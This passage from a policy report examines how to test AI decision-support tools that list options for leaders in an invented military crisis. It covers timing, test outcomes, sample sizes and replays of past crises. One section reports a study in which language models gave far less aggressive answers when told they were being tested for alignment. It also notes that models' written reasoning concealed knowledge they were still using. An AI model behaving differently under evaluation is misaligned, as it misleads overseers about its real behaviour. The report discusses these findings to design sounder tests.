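
### Buying time

The last column gives each option's own deadline, separate from the deadline for the crisis. In Norland the peaceful options are the most urgent. The call and the assurance will lose much of their value once Estmark has publicly charged the airmen, while the battery will probably still be there tomorrow. A general who says that the president must order the strike by six should therefore explain what would change at six. In October 1962 the air strike was the more urgent option, because the Soviet missiles were nearing readiness.

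A leader can also gain time by preparing to act before deciding whether to do so. Norland could ready its aircraft while the president decides whether to launch them, though Estmark may notice and take this for the start of an attack, as governments did with mobilization in 1914. Norland could also ask Sundria to request a one-day extension of the deadline, which Estmark could grant more easily to a neutral state than to Norland.

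While a leader waits, the story may leak, Estmark may move the airmen, and its leaders may say things in public that they cannot take back. Waiting is worthwhile only if new information could change the leader's choice. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgement is true from analysts' confidence in it. For a leader deciding whether to wait, the important part of confidence is how far new information might move the estimate. The page's first two lines therefore give both probability and confidence.

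Suppose experts judge that the assurance would be 6 points better than staying firm if Estmark is afraid, and 6 points worse if Estmark is testing Norland. By the rule applied earlier to the 72-hour suspension, the assurance is the better choice only if the chance of fear exceeds 50 per cent. At noon the chance is 40 per cent, so a president deciding then would stay firm. If the intercepts raise the chance to 70 per cent, the assurance is better by 2.4 points on average (0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 6). If they lower it to 20 per cent, the president stays firm and has lost only the time. The two possible figures average 40 per cent only if the higher one comes up four times in ten, so waiting gains about 1 point on average (0.4 × 2.4). The president should wait if a 90-minute delay would do less harm than that on the same scale.

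The same calculation can show that waiting is pointless. A permanent end to the flights made sense only if the chance of fear exceeded 75 per cent, and the intercepts cannot raise it that far. The scores are invented, and real ones would be rough, but staff don't need scores to ask whether the expected news could change the president's mind.

Fast software may leave a leader less time to decide rather than more. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, argues that decision-makers' biases tend to favour aggression and that AI probably magnifies them, partly by shortening the time for a decision. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, is more hopeful that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent nuclear escalation, provided that governments understand the risks better. Much depends on whether the leader gets the time that the software saves. If staff finish the briefing an hour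 early and ministers then expect a decision an hour early, the president has no extra time to decide.

Norland's president could schedule the decision for 14:00, half an hour after the intercepts are due and an hour before the first option expires. The telephone call to Estmark can happen sooner, because it rules out so little and Estmark's answer may be the best information available that afternoon.

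## Testing whether the adviser widens the range

Norland's page showed options from five families, but the staff might have thought of all five without an adviser. A buyer, or a parliament overseeing the purchase, needs to know what the adviser adds to the work of capable people with the same facts and deadline. No published study appears to have measured this. Possible tests range from an afternoon of computer runs to wargames with hundreds of officials. A buyer can require the cheap tests first and pay for the expensive ones only if the adviser passes.

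### What to record

A useful test records five outcomes, because an adviser can improve one while damaging another.

| Outcome | How to record it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Families considered | Coders count a family when someone proposes a specific option from it and someone else responds | Whether the discussion widened |
| Options people raise alone | All players write a list before any of them sees the adviser's | Whether the adviser adds to people's ideas or replaces them |
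| Final choice | The order the team gives, its family and the force it uses | Whether a wider discussion affected the decision |
| Time used | Minutes from briefing to order, and any attempt to extend the deadline | Whether reading the list cost time for thought |
| Usability | Independent experts judge whether a leader could order each added option now | Whether the adviser padded its list |

The experts should not know whether a person or a machine wrote an option, so an editor has to put all the options into the same format. The editor should also remove mentions of the adviser from the transcripts, since coders who know which teams had it might look harder for variety.

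The Air Force's DASH-3 trial, reported by Breaking Defense (2026), measured time and the share of viable options. A planning tool can do well on both even if every option is a strike.

Nobody can mark the final choice right or wrong, because nobody knows how Estmark would have responded. The choice is still worth recording, because a change in the discussion doesn't guarantee a change in the decision. In the large trial of AI facilitation, groups shared more facts but didn't make better decisions.

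### Why less escalation is not enough

Suppose 97 teams play Norland's crisis without the adviser and 97 with it. The number ordering a strike falls from 50 to 30, but 39 teams in each group consider mediation. The adviser has made teams less likely to order a strike, perhaps by stressing casualties or by leaving strikes off its list, but no more likely to consider mediation. An adviser that suggested only telephone calls could produce the same fall in strikes.

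The opposite result is also possible. If 50 teams in each group order a strike, but 58 teams with the adviser consider mediation compared with 39 without it, the adviser has widened the range. The extra teams saw a peaceful option and rejected it, which a leader is entitled to do.

A low escalation score can also come from the test itself. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". With that sentence, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings. One model's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

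The sentence also changed which factors most influenced the answers. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence in 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the most influence in 12, largely because success and public support had less. The sentence was unusually blunt, and subtler hints may have less effect. Even so, a buyer who announces a safety test may see calmer advice than ministers will later receive. Testers should run the same crises with and without signs of a test, and compare the families of options offered as well as the amount of force.

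### Repeated questions

The easiest test to run needs only computer time. The tester could take 20 invented crises, word each in three ways, present each wording from both sides, and run every version 22 times, which is enough to find most options that turn up in one run out of ten. That produces 2,640 lists of options. Software can sort the options into families while people check a sample.

The versions should differ in ways that ought not to matter, such as the order of answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose from a menu, then saw the same menu with the positions swapped. Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one option was plainly better, but 42 per cent of those between equally good options. Crisis options are often closely matched, so the adviser's ranking may be least reliable when the leader's choice is hardest.

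The size of the effect of order varies. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the answers in their nuclear benchmark, and on escalation questions the models chose each of the five positions between 17 and 23 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance. But on arms control, the model Llama picked the second of two answers 65 per cent of the time. An adviser that writes its own options has no list of answers to shuffle, but the tester can reorder the facts, the interests and the families in its instructions.

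In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter a model's advice more than random sampling did. The five models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so a buyer should repeat the test on the current product.

The tester should also replace Norland with real countries. If France gets an offer of mediation in 60 per cent of lists and Pakistan in 20 per cent, the vendor should have to explain the gap.

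These runs are enough to rule out an adviser but not to approve one. If mediation never appears under any wording, ministers won't get it from the adviser. Even if it appears often, nobody yet knows whether ministers will take it up. The results also apply only to the system tested. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the base model, so the buyer should test the product as installed and repeat the test after every update.

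### Replaying past crises

A tester can check the adviser's list of options against the record of a real crisis, but has to guess what a good list would contain for an invented one. For example, the tester could give the adviser the papers that Kennedy had on October 16, 1962 and compare its list with the transcript of that day's meetings.

Replaying a past crisis is a difficult test because the model has read how the crisis ended. *From Script to Stage* (2025) describes a replay of the Cuban missile crisis with one AI player for each superpower, scored by how closely their moves and the outcome matched history. A model could score well by remembering what happened. Matching history is also the wrong aim, because the adviser should improve on the list of options the officials drew up. The outbreak of the First World War presents the same memory problem, since 1914 is among the most written-about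 crises in any model's training texts. Scholars were trying to simulate it by 1967, and *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) is an early attempt to replay the world wars with language models.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training ended and some after. The models did much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 per cent of that gap overall, but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it would not have revealed that they were still using that knowledge. Models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest explanations but had the largest remaining gaps.

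A tester can directly measure what a model remembers. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether American economic growth in that quarter was above 2 per cent. Models whose training had ended too early to know the answers still scored up to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because they had learned which eras tended to have strong growth. So a score above 0.5 doesn't necessarily show memory. For crises, the tester could give the adviser a date and two countries, ask whether their dispute ended in war, and compare its score with that of a model whose training ended before the outcome.

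Disguising a historical crisis only partly prevents a model from recognizing it. The 1960 shootdown of the RB-47 could become the seizure of a survey ship, with new names and a different decade. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of similar tests in finance, points out that removing names can change the task and still leave clues to the episode. For example, a model would soon recognize a disguised case in which two airmen go home just after a new president takes office. The review also warns that a model's failure to recall something when asked does not prove that it lacks the information.

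A better check is to change the facts and see whether the advice changes too. League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812 in their Napoleonic wargames, whatever the state of the game. They propose starting from the exact historical record and departing from it step by step to find where a model stops repeating history. In a replay of the Cuban missile crisis, the tester could make all the missiles operational on the first day. If the adviser still presented the air strike as urgent because the missiles were not yet ready, it would be repeating its training data.

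*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained only on text from 1700 to 1913, which therefore can't know how the July 1914 crisis ended. But it answered only 43 per cent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, against 77 per cent for a smaller modern model, so a poor list of options from it might reflect limited ability rather than ignorance of how the crisis ended. Keeping later knowledge out is also hard. A larger model from another team, supposedly limited to text from before 1931, correctly named the American president of 1936.

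Newly declassified papers allow a cleaner test. The tester picks a crisis whose public course is well known but whose internal papers were released after the model's training ended. The model may know that prisoners came home, for example, but it can't have read the memorandum that proposed how to get them released. The tester then counts the families of options in the papers that the adviser finds, those it misses and any it adds. Governments can run the same test on files that are still secret, using a closed network. Declassified cases need replacing over time, because the next version of the model will probably have read the papers.

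A clean replay can show whether the adviser, given the facts officials had, finds the options they found or overlooked, but not whether an unused option would have worked or whether anyone in the room would have listened.

### Wargames with people

Only a test with people can answer the buyer's main question. Teams of five play Norland's cabinet, and every player first writes a private list of options. The organisers then draw lots to decide which half of the teams receives the adviser's list, while the other half spends the same time in further discussion. Because the assignment is random, cleverer or calmer players in one group are unlikely to explain a large difference between the groups.

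A third group of teams should receive a printed card naming the eight families. If they consider as many families as the teams with the adviser, Norland needs only the card.

Think tanks have already run crisis games in this way. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises run as a randomised trial in 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, advised an invented nuclear power whose ally was under attack by a nuclear rival. The organisers split them between two rooms with identical briefings, except that only one group knew how far the rival had built AI into its forces. The rival's moves followed a script, so both groups faced the same crisis.

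The groups didn't differ significantly in their first responses, in the targets they chose or in how they judged the nuclear risk. In the last round, however, the players who lacked information about the rival's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response than the others. CSIS says it needs more observations and a wider mix of players.

The games can't show whether an adviser widens a list of options, because no player had an adviser. Players also chose from a menu of 24 options, six each for diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. More than 60 per cent in each group combined several of these instruments, but all four were already on the menu. Norland's teams would have to write their own options.

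The scripted rival in the CSIS games is worth copying with one change. It escalated every round whatever the players did, so over three rounds players learn that restraint fails. Estmark's script should let some offers succeed, and the main measurement should come from the first round, before players have learned how the rival behaves.

Tests can also use realistic equipment. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of a military targeting system to examine human judgement. Norland's test can use the adviser itself.

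### How many teams

Suppose that 40 per cent of teams consider mediation without the adviser and that the buyer wants to detect a rise to 60 per cent. By the usual standards, the test should have at most a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average, the number of teams in each group is

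n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p̄ is 0.5. The first term in the brackets is 1.386 and the second is 0.582. The square of their sum is 3.87, and dividing by 0.2², or 0.04, gives about 97 teams per arm. The trial needs 194 teams, or 970 players in teams of five. Adding the printed card would take another 97 teams.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more teams. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent, for example, needs 388 per group. Testing all eight families separately makes a false positive more likely, and the simplest correction for this raises the requirement from 97 to 159 teams per group.

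The table shows what games of the sizes already played could detect, assuming two equal groups.

| Game | Participants | Units to compare | Chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2023 | National security professionals | 29 players | About 18% |
| Lamparth and colleagues | National security experts | 48 teams | About 28% |
| Kertzer and colleagues, groups with a leader | Members of the public, online | 365 groups | About 97% |

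The CSIS figure is generous, because players who talk in the same room influence one another and so are not 29 independent cases. The second game, the Taiwan Strait experiment in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), had 214 players. With 24 teams in each group, it would reliably detect only a rise from 40 to about 79 per cent. The figures for the online groups come from Zhu and colleagues, who used them to check their simulations.

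Finding no difference in a game with 48 teams would therefore be weak evidence about the adviser's effect. A vendor could still present the result as proof that the software does no harm, or a critic could present it as proof that the software does no good.

Counting the families each team considers would require fewer teams than recording only whether a team considered mediation, because a count carries more information. If the adviser raised the average from 3.0 to 3.6 and teams typically varied by 1.2 families, 63 teams per group would be enough. Having each team play two different crises, one with the adviser and one without, in random order, could also reduce the number needed, though habits from the first game may carry over to the second. It would be sensible to run a large online trial with the public first, then a smaller one with officials to see whether the effect is in the same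 direction.

Rautenbach makes the general case for such experiments, with rules simple enough that organisers can run the game dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI support. An earlier tradition relied on single, elaborate games. Proud Prophet, an American game held in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, shocked its players and contributed to a change in policy. A government can learn of a danger from one such game, but can't use it to measure what software adds.

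### Games without people

Games between models cost far less than games with officials, but researchers disagree about what they show. Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat them as wargames. They argue that a wargame studies human judgement under pressure, and that organisers question players afterwards because the reasons for their decisions matter as much as the decisions themselves. Cohen adds that human players, like real officials, have grudges and preferences and forget things.

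The evidence supports part of this criticism. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate a team's discussion, the players kept up what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Members of Zhu and colleagues' simulated groups agreed more closely than people did on two of three tasks. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but the fault is serious here because a wide list of options depends partly on people who see things differently.

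League and Dawson defend AI-only games, but accept that we learn more from them about models than about how people would fight a war. They argue that machine decisions deserve study in their own right, since officials will probably use AI when making decisions. Human games also vary with the players' backgrounds and moods and with the umpires. With a model, a researcher can fix the version, change one feature and play hundreds of games in hours. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario would separate the effect of goals from that of menus.

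They also say the main limit of using many runs is that each run of the same model repeats its bias. More runs make the results more precise without removing that bias, so the results need a comparison from outside the model.

The dispute matters less to a buyer than to a scholar of war, because the adviser is a model. AI-only games can show which instruction, temperature or mix of models gives the widest range of options, and whether that range shrinks as a simulated crisis gets worse. Finding out whether a minister takes up mediation requires studying people.

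Simulated teams can't make up for missing human teams either. Zhu and colleagues' simulations usually got the direction of an effect right, but adding simulated answers to a quarter of the human data from their individual experiments barely changed the average error in the estimated effect, which was 0.085, against 0.086 for the human data alone. When the human sample over-represented some kinds of people, adding the simulations made the estimates worse on average.

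Panda and Reddie suggest a more useful way to save money, by letting models write the background papers, prepare answers to players' questions and sort the transcripts. That would make it cheaper to run 194 human teams without replacing any of them.

### Signs of failure in use

An adviser that passes every test can still narrow the list later, as staff get used to it. Real crises are too rare for statistics, so Norland would have to look for trouble in its regular exercises. These signs should prompt a review:

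- Planners' own lists get shorter, or planners stop writing them before they open the adviser.
- The leader's page repeats the adviser's wording and order.
- The same few families recur in crises with little in common, such as a captured crew and a cyberattack on a bank.
- A family always appears with the same vague option, and nobody ever argues for it.
- Several ministries arrive with matching lists.
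- A family disappears after the vendor updates the model.

One sign alone may be harmless, since planners might copy the adviser's wording because it is clear. Copying is more worrying when their own lists are shrinking too. Suppose that in January the planners write options from four families and the adviser adds two more. By December the planners write options from only two families and the adviser supplies the other four. The president's page still covers six families, so anyone who checks only the page will miss the change.

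Norland can catch this by holding every third exercise without the adviser and comparing the planners' lists with those they wrote before the purchase. If the lists have become narrower, the planners need practice, and the president needs to know how few options the staff would produce if the system went down.
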